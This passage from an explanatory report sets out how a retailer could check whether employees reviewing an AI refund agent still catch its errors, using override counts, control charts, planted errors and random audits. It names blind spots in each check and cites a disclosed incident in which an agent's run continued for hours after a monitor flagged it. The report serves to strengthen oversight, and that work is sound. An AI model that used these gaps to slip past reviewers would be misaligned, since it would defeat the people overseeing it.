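Counting rewordings and changed decisions together can hide a rise in changed decisions. Suppose the retailer's employees reword 600 of the agent's letters each month and change 198 of its decisions. If changed decisions rise to 296 and rewordings stay constant, the combined count rises by only 12%, although changed decisions have risen by about half. The logging format that Shahid and colleagues propose would record the two separately, but it is a draft specification, and nobody has yet shown that separate counts predict failures better than the total.

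A shift in the mix of work can also hide a change in the agent's performance. Suppose half of May's claims are simple and half disputed, and employees override 1% of the simple ones and 7% of the disputed ones. The overall rate is 4%. In June, the agent gets worse at disputed claims, and employees override 10% of them and still 1% of the simple ones, but only a third of the claims are disputed. The overall rate is still 4%. If the retailer applied June's two rates to May's mix of claims, the result would be 5.5%, which would reveal the problem.

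Comparing like with like in this way is called stratification, and it can apply to reviewers as well as tasks. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users, so a company should compare each group's interruption rate with that group's own past rate. How long a reviewer has been working can also matter within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, cites a study in which airport screeners' performance on planted images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

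The results from hospital doctors and code review are another reason to compare within one kind of work, but splitting the data this way leaves less in each group. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, every group needs the 8,150 proposals per period calculated earlier, so a small company may have enough data for only two or three groups.

### Alarms for falls as well as rises

A fall in corrections can be more dangerous than a jump, which most people would investigate. In the earlier example, employees who began to read less carefully made 148 corrections a month instead of 198, while missed failures rose from 100 to 150. A control chart like those used for hospital alerts would catch this drop. With 10,000 proposals and an average of 198 corrections a month, limits set three standard deviations from the average are about 156 and 240, so 148 is below the lower limit. If corrections cluster, the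 limits should be wider.

The chart would not flag the earlier month in which employees caught one bad refund in eight and missed 700, because that month's 192 corrections are close to the usual 198.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking review time. Employees may have stopped reading if they spend less time on each proposal but approve as many as before, or if the agent's work becomes more complex but reviews take no longer. This is only a suggestion, although the programmers in the experiment with silent defects did spend less time on the tasks where they missed a defect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff.

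A growing queue of flags awaiting review is another warning. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, then to human review, and finally to a repair. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If flags arrive faster than people can review them, the delays will grow even if every flag is correct.

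### A monthly protocol for one agent

The table shows how the retailer could combine these checks. In this example, employees review all 10,000 proposals made each month. They normally make 100 justified corrections and 98 unneeded ones, and they miss 100 bad refunds.

| Check | Monthly sample | Staff hours | Result that calls for action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count corrections by kind and task | All | 0 | Fewer than 156 or more than 240 changed decisions | Use the other checks to find out whether the agent, the employees or the work has changed |
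| Recheck corrections | All (about 198) | 10 | More than 120 were unneeded | Clarify the refund policy for employees |
| Read employees' reasons | All | 5 | One serious failure of a new kind | Search all recent payments for the same pattern that day |
| Plant common errors | 100 | 8 | Employees catch fewer than 40 | Give each employee fewer proposals to review, and audit more approvals |
| Plant split refunds | 20 | 2 | Employees catch two or fewer | Add an automatic check that links payments to the same customer |
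| Audit approvals against original records | 300 at random | 50 | Eight or more are bad | Suspend the agent for the affected type of claim |

At $40 an hour, the 75 hours cost $3,000 a month, or 30 cents per proposal. If employees spend two minutes reviewing each proposal, the checks add a little over a fifth to the cost of review. Audits account for two-thirds of the added cost because the auditor has to find the original records. The software must cancel every planted refund before any money moves and exclude it from the correction count.

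These checks would distinguish the two months that looked alike in the log. In the month with 198 corrections, employees would catch about 50 of the 100 common planted errors, and the audit would find about 3 bad approvals. In the month with 192 corrections, they would catch about 12, and the audit would find about 21.

Smaller changes would be harder to see. If 1% of approvals are normally bad, a monthly audit of 300 will find eight or more bad ones by chance in about one month in 100. It will find that many about nine times in ten if the share rises to 4%, but only about one time in four if it rises to 2%. The retailer could pool several months of audits to detect a smaller rise. It should also avoid ranking individual employees by their results. With five employees, each would see only about 20 common planted errors a month and would need five months to reach the 100 that gave airport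 screeners a reliability of 0.7.

Parts of this protocol have been used in practice. Airports have shown that planted images can identify weaker screeners, hospitals have found faults by reading comments, and control charts have detected broken alerts in old hospital data. The rule of three follows from probability theory and needs no trial. Planting errors for people who review AI agents at work is still a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole protocol. The thresholds and costs in the table are illustrative, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

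The retailer's manager still has to decide whether the agent can pay small refunds without review. Counting the failures that employees miss is not enough, because without review the failures they now catch would also get through. The manager therefore needs a random sample of all proposed small refunds, including those that employees corrected. If the retailer can accept at most 0.5% bad refunds, it needs about 600 audits without a failure. If the agent's failure rate on small refunds is 2%, those audits will find about 12 bad ones, and review should stay. If they find none and the manager removes review, the audits have to continue, because the override log for small refunds will be empty.
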